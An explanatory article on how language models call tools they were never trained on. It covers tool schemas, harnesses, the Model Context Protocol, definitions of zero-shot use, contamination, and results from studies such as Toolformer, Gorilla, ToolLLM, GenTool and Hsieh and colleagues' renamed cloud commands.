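# How well language models use tools they were never trained on

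## How a language model calls a tool it is handed

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing the next word or piece of a word and adding it to the input. On its own, it can only describe actions, not perform them, and tool use is the usual way around this limit. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software finds the request in the model's output, runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. A tool is any program, service or device that a model can operate this way, such as a weather lookup or a motor with a network connection.

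Developers can train a model on a particular tool. Current models can also often use a tool that never appeared in their training if developers give them the tool with a written description.

This matters to AI safety because some tools are actuators, meaning that a system can use them to change the world outside itself. A tool that opens a valve is an actuator, but one that only reports the pressure is not. Some in the field claim that broad knowledge lets a single model exploit actuators its developers never trained it on, because it knows enough to understand a description of them and work from it. They say that narrow systems, such as a chess program with little knowledge outside chess, cannot do this.

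### The model and the software around it

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. That text covers programming manuals, thermostats and tomato growing, among much else, and predicting it well requires some grasp of those subjects. Later stages train the model to answer requests, partly by imitating good answers and partly by trial and reward. These stages usually include tool-use training, in which the model practises calling tools in general.

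In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, the researcher Nathan Lambert divides a present-day system into the model's weights, the tools and the harness. The harness is the ordinary software that shows tools to the model, runs its calls and returns the results. Lambert gives two examples of requests that the weights can't handle alone. The model needs a web search to name the current president, who may have taken office after training ended, and it needs a tool that acts on the computer to sort the papers in a user's downloads folder.

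When the harness runs the model in a loop, so that each result informs the next action, people call the combination an agent. Lambert reports that one attempt at a training task for Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, can span thousands of tool calls.

The harness also makes a large difference to how capable a model looks. Lambert cites an Nvidia experiment on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Before further training, the same model scored 3.8% through a harness called Codex and 34.6% through another called Qwen Code. Lambert attributes the gap to the model already being familiar with Qwen Code, and further training through Codex raised its Codex score to 26.4%. A poor result with a new tool may therefore have little to do with the tool and may instead come from a surrounding format the model has not met before.

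### One call, step by step

Take an invented case. A grower has a greenhouse with motorised roof vents and a small control program that moves them. To put the vents within a model's reach, the grower writes a tool description, which is the text the model will get about the tool: its name, its purpose, its inputs and sometimes a longer manual. The machine-readable part is the schema, which lists each input with its type and marks the ones that every call must include. In the format that Anthropic's *Define tools* lays out for developers who use the company's Claude models, the description looks like this:

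```json
{
  "name": "set_vent",
  "description": "Sets how far the roof vents in one zone of the greenhouse stand open.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "zone": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The zone whose vents should move"
      },
      "percent_open": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 0,
        "maximum": 100,
        "description": "0 is shut, 100 is fully open"
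      }
    },
    "required": ["zone", "percent_open"]
  }
}
```

The grower then types a request: the tomatoes are too hot, so open the vents above them halfway.

Before the model produces anything, Anthropic's interface assembles its input by joining a short instruction on how to format calls, the tool definitions, any standing instructions from the developer and, last, the grower's message. For Claude Opus 5.5, the fixed instruction takes up 286 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models process text, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The tool definitions add to that total. The model therefore receives the description of the vents as text, just like the grower's message, and the input contains nothing else about them. The model never sees the code that drives the motors, because only the schema and the results reach it, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

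From this input the model generates a tool call, the structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs:

```json
{"name": "set_vent", "input": {"zone": "tomatoes", "percent_open": 50}}
```

The schema does not define "halfway" as 50. The model inferred that, and it would have had to infer more if the grower had only complained about the heat, because the description does not include the fact that open vents cool a greenhouse.

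The harness finds the call in the model's output and checks it against the schema. Both inputs are present, one is a string and the other is a whole number between 0 and 100, so the call passes. Had the model written "half" for `percent_open`, the check would have failed. Some systems prevent mistakes of that sort altogether by blocking, during generation, any token that would break the schema. That guarantees a well-formed call. It does nothing for a well-formed call to the wrong place, which is what this one is. The harness passes the call to the control program, and the control program has no zone called "tomatoes". It returns an error:

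```text
No zone "tomatoes". Known zones: east (tomatoes), west (cucumbers), nursery (seedlings).
```

The harness adds this line to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model: description, request, failed call and error. The model generates a second call:

```json
{"name": "set_vent", "input": {"zone": "east", "percent_open": 50}}
```

This time the vents move, and the control program returns "East vents at 50%". The harness passes this result to the model, which writes the grower a sentence without making another call, and the loop ends. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same back-and-forth for its models, so the pattern is not unique to Claude.

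The error message in the example gave the model much of the help it needed to correct its call. A bare "invalid zone" would have left it to guess again. The greenhouse message copies the style of a code sample from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, in which a request for a note that does not exist returns a list of the notes that do. The protocol's official specification separates errors by whether the model is likely to recover from them. A value out of range or a date in the wrong format should come back to the model as feedback for another attempt. The specification classes faults in the structure of the request separately, as errors that models are less likely to fix. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude makes two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user.

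When a call is valid but wrong, there is no error message to help the model correct it. Suppose the grower had asked for open vents without mentioning any plants. According to Anthropic, its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice a missing input and ask for it. Other times a model guesses. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model fills in New York. A wrong guess does little harm in a weather lookup, but with `set_vent` it could chill a tray of seedlings. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call before it runs, but whoever builds the harness can leave this out.

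The model also depends on the result being true. If the east motor had jammed and the control program had reported 50% anyway, the model would have passed the false report on to the grower, because nothing in its input would have pointed to a problem.

The model's weights did not change during any of this. Adding `set_vent` meant adding some lines of text to the model's input, and deleting those lines would remove the tool from the next request. The same weights can serve the greenhouse and an accountant's office at the same time, with different tools in each. Developers can therefore give a model a new tool years after its training ended, and the tools it may later operate are not limited to those in its training.

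### How a service announces its tools

In the greenhouse example, somebody typed the description into one application. Doing that for every service and every application multiplies the work, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses this problem. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic. Anthropic released MCP as an open standard on 25 November 2024, explaining in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new source of data needed its own custom connection. A year later, Anthropic donated the standard to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, as announced in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025).

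The provider of a service wraps it in a small program called an MCP server. The harness contains the matching part, a client. When the client sends a message named `tools/list`, the server replies with a list of its tools, each with a name, a schema and normally a description in plain language. The harness copies these into the model's input. When the model generates a call, the client forwards the tool's name and the inputs to the server in a message named `tools/call`. The model's side of the exchange is the same as before, but the people who build the harness no longer need to know about the greenhouse.

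The list can also change while the client and server are running. If the grower installs a misting unit and the greenhouse server gains a tool called `set_mister`, the server sends a notice that its list has changed, the client requests the list again, and the model's next input includes the new description. The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already included this notice. Since the release that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July, clients must subscribe to receive such notices, and each list comes with a hint about how long the client may keep using its copy. A server may also vary the list with the requester's permissions, so a visitor to the greenhouse might get the thermometer tool but not the vent tool.

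This works only if the harness acts on the notices. *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding program Cursor, describes Cursor failing to do so in the middle of a session. In one example, a service shows its full set of tools only after the user logs in. Because Cursor doesn't act on the notice, the user has to restart the session before the model can use any of them.

Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) acknowledges that names and descriptions convey what a service can do but not how to handle specific cases. So a server can now publish "skills" alongside its tools. These are longer pieces of guidance that Claude loads only when a task calls for them. A greenhouse skill might explain how far to open the vents on a windy day.

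The protocol has spread quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who maintain it, count more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads don't measure users, since an automated system that reinstalls its software every night is counted each time. Two other figures reflect use more closely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's public directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July and that millions of people used them daily. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, though it gives no absolute number, and January's may have been small. Most connections are to software, but some are to hardware. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention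 a server that passes instructions to robot dogs and industrial machines without any change to the robots' own code.

### What counts as zero-shot use

Zero-shot use means using a tool from its description, with no worked examples ("shots") and no training on that tool. The grower's first request called for zero-shot use, provided the model had not been trained on `set_vent`.

A model can also be given demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task and the correct calls, placed in its input. The grower could have included an earlier request about the cucumbers with the call that fulfilled it, and the model could have copied the pattern, including the zone name. Anthropic's format has a field for sample inputs, which are slightly weaker than demonstrations because they leave out the task that prompted them. Each sample adds roughly 20 to 200 tokens. A strict zero-shot test would exclude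 both demonstrations and sample inputs.

Using a tool after training on it is different, because the training has changed the model's weights to suit the tool. Early tool-using models mostly worked this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names Toolformer, which could use a calculator, a calendar and a few other aids, and Gorilla, whose developers trained it to use 1,645 programming interfaces. The practice continues for common tools. Anthropic publishes schemas for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. It advises developers to prefer them, saying that Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors more gracefully than with a custom tool that does the same job. Anthropic's guide gives no measurements to support this, but the company is well placed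 to know. If it is right, a model's success with a familiar tool overstates how well it would use an equivalent new one.

A model's use of `set_vent` still counts as zero-shot if the model was trained on thousands of other tools but not on `set_vent` itself.

Retries are harder to classify. The corrected call to the east zone followed an error message but no worked example, so it still meets the definition, even though the message supplied a fact missing from the description. The model would have failed a test that scores only first attempts but passed one that allows retries. Long sessions are harder still to classify, because by the twentieth vent adjustment of the day, the model's input contains nineteen earlier requests with the calls that worked, which are effectively demonstrations. A published success rate for "unseen" tools is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts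 the model had and what its input already contained.

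## Deciding whether a tool is new to the model

Zero-shot use requires that a tool was absent from the model's training, which outsiders can seldom confirm. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes pretraining a single model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text to check whether it includes the manual for a particular greenhouse controller, and many developers don't publish their training text. Testers therefore choose or build a tool that is unlikely to be in the training data, then consider how it could have got there. If the training data contained material from the test, or something close to it, a good score partly measures memory. This problem is usually called contamination.

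### Grades of novelty

Renaming a familiar tool makes it new in the weakest sense. Suppose the grower's vent program were a popular commercial product, and a tester changed only the name `set_vent` to `adjust_17`. If a model still used it correctly, that would show that it doesn't need the name, but not that it could learn the tool from the description. The model might recognize the product from its inputs, units and error messages, and then use what it learned about it in training. Leakage is certain here, because the tester starts from a tool the model knows. The more of the interface the tester disguises, the stronger the evidence that a successful model learned the tool from the description. The next section describes an experiment with renamed cloud commands.

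Other tools do a familiar job through an unpublished interface. One is the grower's own `set_vent`, whose schema exists only in the greenhouse. Any large model has been trained on plenty of text about ventilation and plenty of functions that take a percentage, so a success shows that it can apply what it learned in training to an unfamiliar set of inputs. That is most of what people want from tool use in practice. The test fails if the interface is too conventional. Thousands of public programs have an input like `percent_open`, and a model trained on them could fill it in correctly without using the description. A tool that sets the vent in notches from the closed position would be a better test than one that uses a percentage.

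Release dates can help show that a tool is new to a model, but they aren't conclusive. If a model's training text stops in June, it cannot contain the finished manual of a thermostat that went on sale in October, so a model that runs the thermostat correctly presumably learned the product's peculiarities from the description. But the relevant dates can be unclear. A developer may state one cutoff for pretraining and use newer material in later stages, and manufacturers often publish previews months before a launch. A model with a web search tool can also look up the manual during the test. Even a reliable date doesn't show how different the product is from earlier ones, since the October thermostat may have inherited nearly all of its commands from last year's. The section on laboratory equipment describes a real module released after the model's cutoff.

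Some companies write small programming languages for their own machines and keep the manual in-house. If a model writes a working program in such a language from the manual alone, it has learned the language's words and rules from that manual, which is about as strong a result as a test from documents can give. General knowledge of programming still helps, though, and the language is less new to the model if it borrows its grammar from a public one. The language can also leak. Employees paste pages of the manual into chatbots, whose owners may train on the conversations, and a researcher who publishes the test puts the language on the web, where later models can train on it. If the manual includes sample programs, the test isn't strictly zero-shot.

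When a tool keeps a familiar name but its behaviour changes, what the model remembers can lead it to the wrong call. Suppose an update reversed the vent program's scale, so that 0 now meant fully open. A correct call would then be good evidence that the model followed the description, unless the changed version had leaked into its training data. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried something similar in *Gorilla* with public machine-learning models, which programmers load with a one-line call. When they edited the document in the input to name a newer version of an image model, or a different place to download it from, their own model's calls changed to match. They show two such cases and give no success rate. Their documents also had a field containing the correct call, so the model could have copied it. A reversed scale is harder because the model has to work out a new value.

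Testers can check whether a tool is new to a model by removing the tool's description and asking for the call anyway. Patil and colleagues did this, for other reasons, with TensorFlow Hub, a public collection of machine-learning models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a correct call 42% of the time with no document in its input, so a good part of the collection was not new to it. A low score is weaker evidence that a tool is new, because a model may recognise a call in a document even when it can't produce the exact spelling unaided.

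### From five tools to tens of thousands

The significance of a success with a new tool also depends on how much the model was trained to use other tools, and such training has increased greatly since 2023.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, worked with just five: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. They wrote a few demonstrations for each and had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, insert possible calls into ordinary web text. Then they ran the calls and kept the useful ones, with an exact definition of useful. A model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts a stretch of text. Let L⁺ be the loss on the next few words when the model has both the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without the result, taking the lower of two cases, no call at all and a call with no answer. A call stayed in the text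 if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. For example, if a sentence reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the calculator's answer of 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, and the call stays. Training on the text with the surviving calls in it gave them Toolformer.

Schick and colleagues call their tests zero-shot because the input held no worked examples of the task, but the model had trained on all five tools. Users could not add a sixth tool just by describing it. They had to write new demonstrations and train the model again.

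Gorilla accepted documentation as input, which in principle let it use tools that were not in its training data. Patil and colleagues drew its 1,645 interfaces from three public collections and had GPT-4 write ten requests for each. For the test, they held back some pairs of request and interface, but not whole interfaces. Nearly every interface in the test must therefore have appeared in training with other requests, so the headline results measure how well Gorilla handled new requests for known tools. Its scores without documentation confirm this, since it wrote 84% of the TensorFlow Hub calls correctly from memory.

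Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, held whole tools back from training. They collected 16,464 interfaces from 3,451 tools on RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and had ChatGPT write requests and search for sequences of calls that satisfied them. They trained ToolLLaMA, a model with about 7 billion weights, on the resulting 126,486 examples. They tested it on new requests for tools from training, new tools in categories from training, and new tools in new categories. They gave the same tests to ChatGPT, which had not been trained on these examples. The table gives the percentage of single-tool requests that each model completed.

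| Test | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| New requests, tools from training | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| New tools, categories from training | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| New tools, new categories | 62.0 | 60.5 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools, meaning those absent from its tool-use training, than on old ones. ChatGPT's score also rose on the new-tool requests, so they may have been slightly easier, but ToolLLaMA shows no steady decline relative to ChatGPT either. The result has two weaknesses. A ChatGPT-based judge decided which requests counted as complete, though it agreed with human judges 87% of the time. RapidAPI's documents were also already public, so the underlying model may have seen some of them in pretraining.

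*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) later tested models on picking the right tool from a few similar ones and filling in its inputs, without running the calls. ToolLLaMA did less well here, picking the right tool only 18% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of about the same size, managed 41% with no extra training. He, Neville and colleagues suspect a mismatch between ToolLLaMA's training examples and their own test. If so, training on 16,000 interfaces had prepared ToolLLaMA mainly for more interfaces from the same marketplace, presented in the same way.

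Training experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. The 7-billion-weight Mistral model picked the right tool 45% of the time before any extra training, but only 18% of the time after training on a conventional set of single-tool examples. Llama 3.1 8B improved at picking tools after the same training, from 41% to 48%, but its accuracy in naming the inputs dropped from 61% to 43%. More surprisingly, Mistral picked the right tool only 12% of the time when it was trained only on examples closely related to the test. He and colleagues conclude that existing models rely heavily on memorising tools and don't understand how to use them. That may be too broad, because they trained only small models, and narrow training can damage a small model in ways that have nothing to do with tools. The experiments do show that training on tool use can make a model worse with tools it hasn't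 seen.

GenTool addresses this problem by training a model on pairs of examples that share the same request. In some pairs, one example has no suitable tool and the other has one. In the rest, one example has only a weak tool and the other has both the weak tool and a stronger one. GPT-4o invented the 834 weak tools, each a less capable version of an existing tool. For example, a weak restaurant search might list the best places in New York but leave out the cuisines that the user asked about. Because the request is identical in both examples, a model has to base its choice on the tools in its input to do well on both. After training, Mistral rose to 80% and Llama 3.1 8B to 90%, ahead of GPT-4o's 76%. Most of the benefit of the pairing came on requests that had already appeared in training. Compared with training on only one half of each pair, the full method gained 18.4% when a familiar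 request came with an unseen tool, but only 2.8% when both were unseen.

### Practice with invented tools

By then the large developers had begun making tools in bulk. They typically built them as parts of environments, which are small simulated worlds with some data, tools that act on the data, and tasks with a way to check the answers. Kimi's announcement of K2 describes thousands of tools across hundreds of domains, some real MCP tools and some synthetic. An online summary, *kimi K2*, gives the numbers as more than 3,000 real MCP tools and more than 20,000 synthetic ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists another project, AgentScaler, that built its environments from 30,000 interfaces.

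The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how such an environment is built. An automated agent starts with a category such as planning a trip, gathers data from the internet into a database, and writes functions for querying it, such as `get_all_hotels_by_city` and `get_weather_by_city_date`. The agent then writes a task, a solution that may reach the data only through these tools, and a program that checks the result. It gradually makes the task harder and adds tools when the existing ones aren't enough. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

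DeepSeek also checked whether this practice carried over to other tools. It took a version of the model that had learned only by imitation and trained it further by trial and reward, using only the invented tasks. Scores rose substantially on three outside tests, two of which use real MCP servers. A model trained by trial and reward only on coding and web search showed no such improvement. Variety seems to matter more than volume here, since DeepSeek had about 75,000 code and search tasks and only 4,417 invented ones.

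*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the tools in those outside tests did not appear in the model's reinforcement learning. The model could still have learned about them in pretraining. One of the tests includes tasks on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, and every large model already knows something about GitHub. The result is therefore good evidence that practice with some tools improves the use of others, but weaker evidence about tools the model knows nothing about.

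A side experiment comes closer to that. DeepSeek gave 50 of its invented tasks to other companies' models, which could hardly have trained on tools that DeepSeek had generated. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved 62%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%. The tools had familiar functions behind new interfaces, and the failures probably had more to do with the difficulty of the tasks than with the tools. The DeepSeek model that helped create the tasks solved only 12% of them, and finding an itinerary that satisfies a long list of conditions is hard with any interface.

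The best-documented result of this kind from 2026 took far less training. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on synthetic everyday office jobs, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. They used 892 recorded runs for imitation and 343 tasks for trial and reward, then tested the model on 89 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a separate benchmark that uses 20 MCP servers. Its success rate rose from 12.4% to 23.6% after imitation and to 28.1% after trial and reward. (A later section compares the two kinds of training when tool names change.) Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.4% on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues built their tasks separately from the benchmark, but the tools may still be similar, since email and search are common in both kinds of collection. A few hundred tasks can't have taught the model much about the particular services in the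 test. More likely they taught it to work through a long job without skipping steps, and Yu and colleagues did find that trial and reward made the model better at checking its own work and completing plans.

The newest training sets make contamination harder to rule out. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), published in October, describes collecting interfaces and MCP servers from RapidAPI and from Smithery, a public catalogue of MCP servers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, also draws on Smithery. Because live servers are slow and unreliable at scale, its developers had another language model read each server's documentation and make up plausible results. A model can therefore practise with a real service's description and schema without contacting the service or leaving any trace in its records. Anyone who tests a recent model on a tool from a public catalogue should assume that the model has seen it,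 unless the developer can show otherwise.

Lambert reports that Kimi K3's developers created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training. A sandbox is a disposable computer in which the model attempts a task, so the figure mostly measures how often the model practised rather than how many tools it used. Some of the sandboxes held imitations of Gmail, Slack and Notion, so K3's success with the real versions would not be zero-shot in any useful sense.

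### Is it still zero-shot after all that practice?

A tool is new to a model if the model was never trained on that particular tool, even if it was trained on 20,000 others. The model's experience with other tools may give it a head start, but its use of the new one still counts as zero-shot, which doesn't require that the model was never trained to use tools at all. Similarly, a nurse who has worked with forty kinds of infusion pump still has to read the manual to learn how to stop a forty-first.

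The safety concern is also about particular actuators that a model never trained on. General practice with tools makes the model more likely to succeed with one of these, but a developer who has trained it on 20,000 tools has still not foreseen what it will do with the next one.

The objection is stronger against the idea that broad pretrained knowledge explains the ability. If the ability comes mainly from tool-use training, that knowledge explains less of it. The obvious way to check is to look at models that had little or no tool-use training, and the best candidates date from 2022 and 2023.

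Small models did badly. Patil and colleagues tested the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, on TensorFlow Hub requests and gave it the document containing the answer to each one. It wrote a correct call for 13% of the requests and made one up for almost all the others. Qin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models built on LLaMA, and neither completed a single request.

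A score of zero can hide some understanding, though, because a model that gets the format wrong fails even if it chose the right tool. He and colleagues measured the two separately. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced well-formed calls 40% of the time before training on the conventional examples and 99.9% of the time afterward, but its choice of tool improved only from 29% to 32%. Format is evidently quicker to teach than tool choice, at least for a model of that size.

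Stronger models of the same period did much better. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which predates OpenAI's function-calling feature, wrote 95% of the TensorFlow Hub calls correctly when given the right document, up from 42% without one. Copying explains much of that gain, but LLaMA had the same text to copy from. Oddly, GPT-4 managed only 56% with the same documents. Qin and colleagues' test was more demanding, since a model had to plan several calls and deal with real results. On that test, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, completed 43% of requests when it could abandon a failing approach and try another, and 17% when it could not.

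The best-known trials, described by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. They found that it could use search engines and other tools with "very minimal instruction and no demonstrations", as quoted in BigDATAwire (2023). In one trial they asked it to arrange a dinner with three people on a night when everyone was free, and it used the calendar and email tools on offer to look up what it needed. This shows that an early GPT-4 could use tools for such a task, but not how often it would succeed. It also doesn't show whether the model could use an unfamiliar tool, since calendars and email are among the most familiar.

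None of these OpenAI models is a perfect control, because the company has not published their training data, which may have included some practice with tools. They were probably also much larger than LLaMA and had far more training in following instructions, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. Still, tool-use training alone can't easily explain how a model completed 43% of multi-step requests on a marketplace of real services before its developer sold any tool-calling feature. In strong models, a good part of the ability seems to come from pretraining and training in following instructions, and later practice with tools makes it far more dependable.

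Studying newer models is unlikely to show how large each part is, because developers have started to mix the stages. *SynthTools* (2025) reports that synthetic tool environments work well as material for continued pretraining, and the survey of agent environments describes a project that turns text from Wikipedia and the wider web into interactive tasks for the same purpose. Even ordinary prose contains a kind of practice, since a written account of how somebody booked a trip or repaired a pump gives the steps in order. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes extracting multi-step tool-use examples directly from text, with no predefined tools, and models trained on them improved on standard tests. There may therefore be no model that has never practised with tools in any form.

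## Testing whether a written description is enough

In early 2023, developers usually taught a model to use a tool by showing it demonstrations. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether documentation could replace them. A tool's makers usually write documentation anyway, but someone has to write demonstrations specially, and results can vary with the choice of examples. The number of ways to combine tools also grows quickly with the number of tools, so no set of demonstrations can cover them all.

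### Two hundred renamed commands

Google Cloud customers can rent and configure computers by typing commands. Hsieh and colleagues renamed 200 of these commands without changing what they did. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual computer, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They then set 50 questions, each needing at least two commands. One question is how to deploy a program called ocr-xer and run it every two hours. The answer takes three commands, which select the project, deploy the program and schedule it.

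Hsieh and colleagues used Google's own documentation, swapping the names but leaving in the website's links and legal terms. The manuals for all 200 commands were too long for the models of the time, so the researchers used a keyword search to pick the ten most relevant pages for each question and cut the text to 600 words. For demonstrations, they used 5, 10 or 15 of Google's examples, with the names swapped in the same way.

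They scored each answer with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong commands and missing ones. Precision, P, is the share of the model's commands that are right. Recall, R, is the share of the required commands that the model wrote. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model answers the ocr-xer question with two commands, and only one is right. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.4. The table gives the average over the 50 questions for two OpenAI models. For inputs with demonstrations, it shows the best average among the three set sizes.

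| What the model had besides the question | gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Documentation | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Documentation produced more than twice the score that demonstrations did, and adding demonstrations to it didn't help on average. With documentation and 15 demonstrations, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 0.42, but its best run appears to have reached 0.49, so well-chosen demonstrations may still help a little.

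One question shows why demonstrations fell short. The examples showed how to copy data but not how to set a port, the numbered channel for a network connection. The model wrote `-P`, the port option in the Linux program `scp`, instead of `--port`. A model that lacks a fact about a new tool tends to fill the gap with what it knows about a similar one. With the documentation in its input, the model wrote `--port`. It also worked out that it had to create a topic before sending messages to it, a step the question left out.

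The comparison favours documentation in one respect, because the keyword search matched the manual pages to each question, while Hsieh and colleagues describe no such search for the demonstrations. Fifteen demonstrations could not cover all 200 commands, but if they had been chosen to suit each question, they might have covered the two or three commands it needed.

When Hsieh and colleagues varied how much of the documentation they kept, scores rose until about 600 words and then fell. They attributed the fall to the models' difficulty with long inputs. The two models are from 2022 and 2023, and current ones handle far longer inputs, so the 600-word peak is a poor guide to how long a description should be today.

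### Older tests and newer vision tools

Hsieh and colleagues also ran gpt-3.5-turbo on three existing tests. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures. TabMWP has arithmetic problems about tables. NLVRv2 has true-or-false statements about pairs of images. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives those of an earlier system that used demonstrations.

| Test | Neither | Documentation only | Earlier system with demonstrations |
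|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 78.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| TabMWP | 84.1 | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| NLVRv2 | 0.0 | 63.4 | 69.1 |

ScienceQA hardly tests tool use, because the model got 78% of the questions right with no help. NLVRv2 is more informative because the model had to write a short program from 20 image-processing functions whose names it couldn't know without documentation. Documentation raised its accuracy from zero to 63%. Accuracy was somewhat higher with twelve demonstrations, but with only two it averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across different pairs.

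The NLVRv2 result isn't strictly zero-shot, though. Hsieh and colleagues wrote the documentation for these functions themselves and included sample calls, such as a query about a car's colour. The samples show the model what a correct call looks like, but they don't show a whole task.

The same problem affects Hsieh and colleagues' best-known demonstration. They gave the model three image and video tools too recent for it to know: GroundingDINO, which finds a named object in a picture, Segment Anything, which traces its outline, and XMem, which follows it through a video. When asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model wrote a program that found the bench, traced it and used an image generator to put a sofa in its place. To track a cat, it combined all three new tools. Programmers had recently released two popular projects, Grounded-SAM and Track Anything, that do these jobs in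 much the same way, and Hsieh and colleagues say the model re-invented them.

Crediting the model with devising Grounded-SAM on its own is generous, because the central idea was already in its input. The documentation for the outlining tool included a two-line sample in which the object-finding tool locates a fish and the outlining tool takes the result. The model still had to apply the sample to a bench, add the painting step and extend the chain to video, which is useful evidence that it could combine new tools from a description. But Hsieh and colleagues show only a few successes and give no success rate.

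Another weakness of the cloud test, as of any test with renamed tools, is that a model could still recognise much of the original, including words such as "compute" and "scheduler" and the order of the steps. Later researchers made their tests stricter by giving tools meaningless names. The low scores without documentation show that the models couldn't guess the new names, but not how much they learned from the documentation beyond those names.

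A score of 0.45 is far from reliable. An answer with one right command out of three earns some credit but schedules nothing, so the score isn't a success rate. Hsieh and colleagues don't report how often a whole answer was right. Their result shows that documentation helps a great deal, and more than a handful of examples does when there are many tools, but it doesn't show that documentation is enough to get the job done.

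### Whether examples still help

Worked examples matter more to small models. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) tested the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on four kinds of task: calling web services, querying large company databases, navigating websites and typing Linux commands. The average success rates were as follows:

| | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.5% | 25.5% |
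| Five examples | 42.0% | 47.0% |

Five examples alone beat documentation alone by a wide margin, which reverses the order that Hsieh and colleagues found. Kumar credits documentation with only 5 points, but that is its effect when the model already has the examples. Without examples, documentation added 22 points. Models can apparently learn much of what the documentation contains from examples too.

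The gains from examples were also uneven. With documentation already in the input, examples raised success on database queries from 24% to 64% and on web-service calls from 2% to 38%, but on Linux commands by only 4 points. Any model has seen plenty of Linux in training, so it needs little help with how a command should look. The web-service test used strict matching, and all the remaining failures on it were format errors. GPT-5 also scored 38% there, the same as the 3-billion-weight model, so the test probably measures compliance with an expected format, which examples teach well, more than an understanding of the tools. The sample was also small, since 106 failures at a 47% success rate implies about 200 tasks in all.

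With stronger models, examples seem to add less. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, wrote fuller descriptions for tools on real MCP servers, then removed one component at a time to see which mattered. Removing the examples made no statistically detectable difference for any combination of model and subject area. The tests could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

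Anthropic gives developers similar advice. It calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well Claude uses a tool, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. It treats sample inputs as secondary, suggesting them for tools with complicated inputs, such as nested lists, or values that need a particular format. For example, a schema can define a date as a string without showing that it should be written as 2026-12-05, but a single sample shows the format. Anthropic's guide includes no measurements, but its advice fits both experiments, since a sample helps most when the hard part is formatting the call.

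### What happens when descriptions improve

The documentation in the cloud test came from a large company with professional technical writers. Most tools have nothing like it. Hasan and colleagues used a language model to grade the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers against a checklist. The model found at least one flaw in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% didn't make the tool's purpose clear. The checklist may be too strict, since nearly every description failed it, but strictness is a less likely explanation for the 56%. In a larger survey of 10,831 servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,449, nearly a third, gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns.

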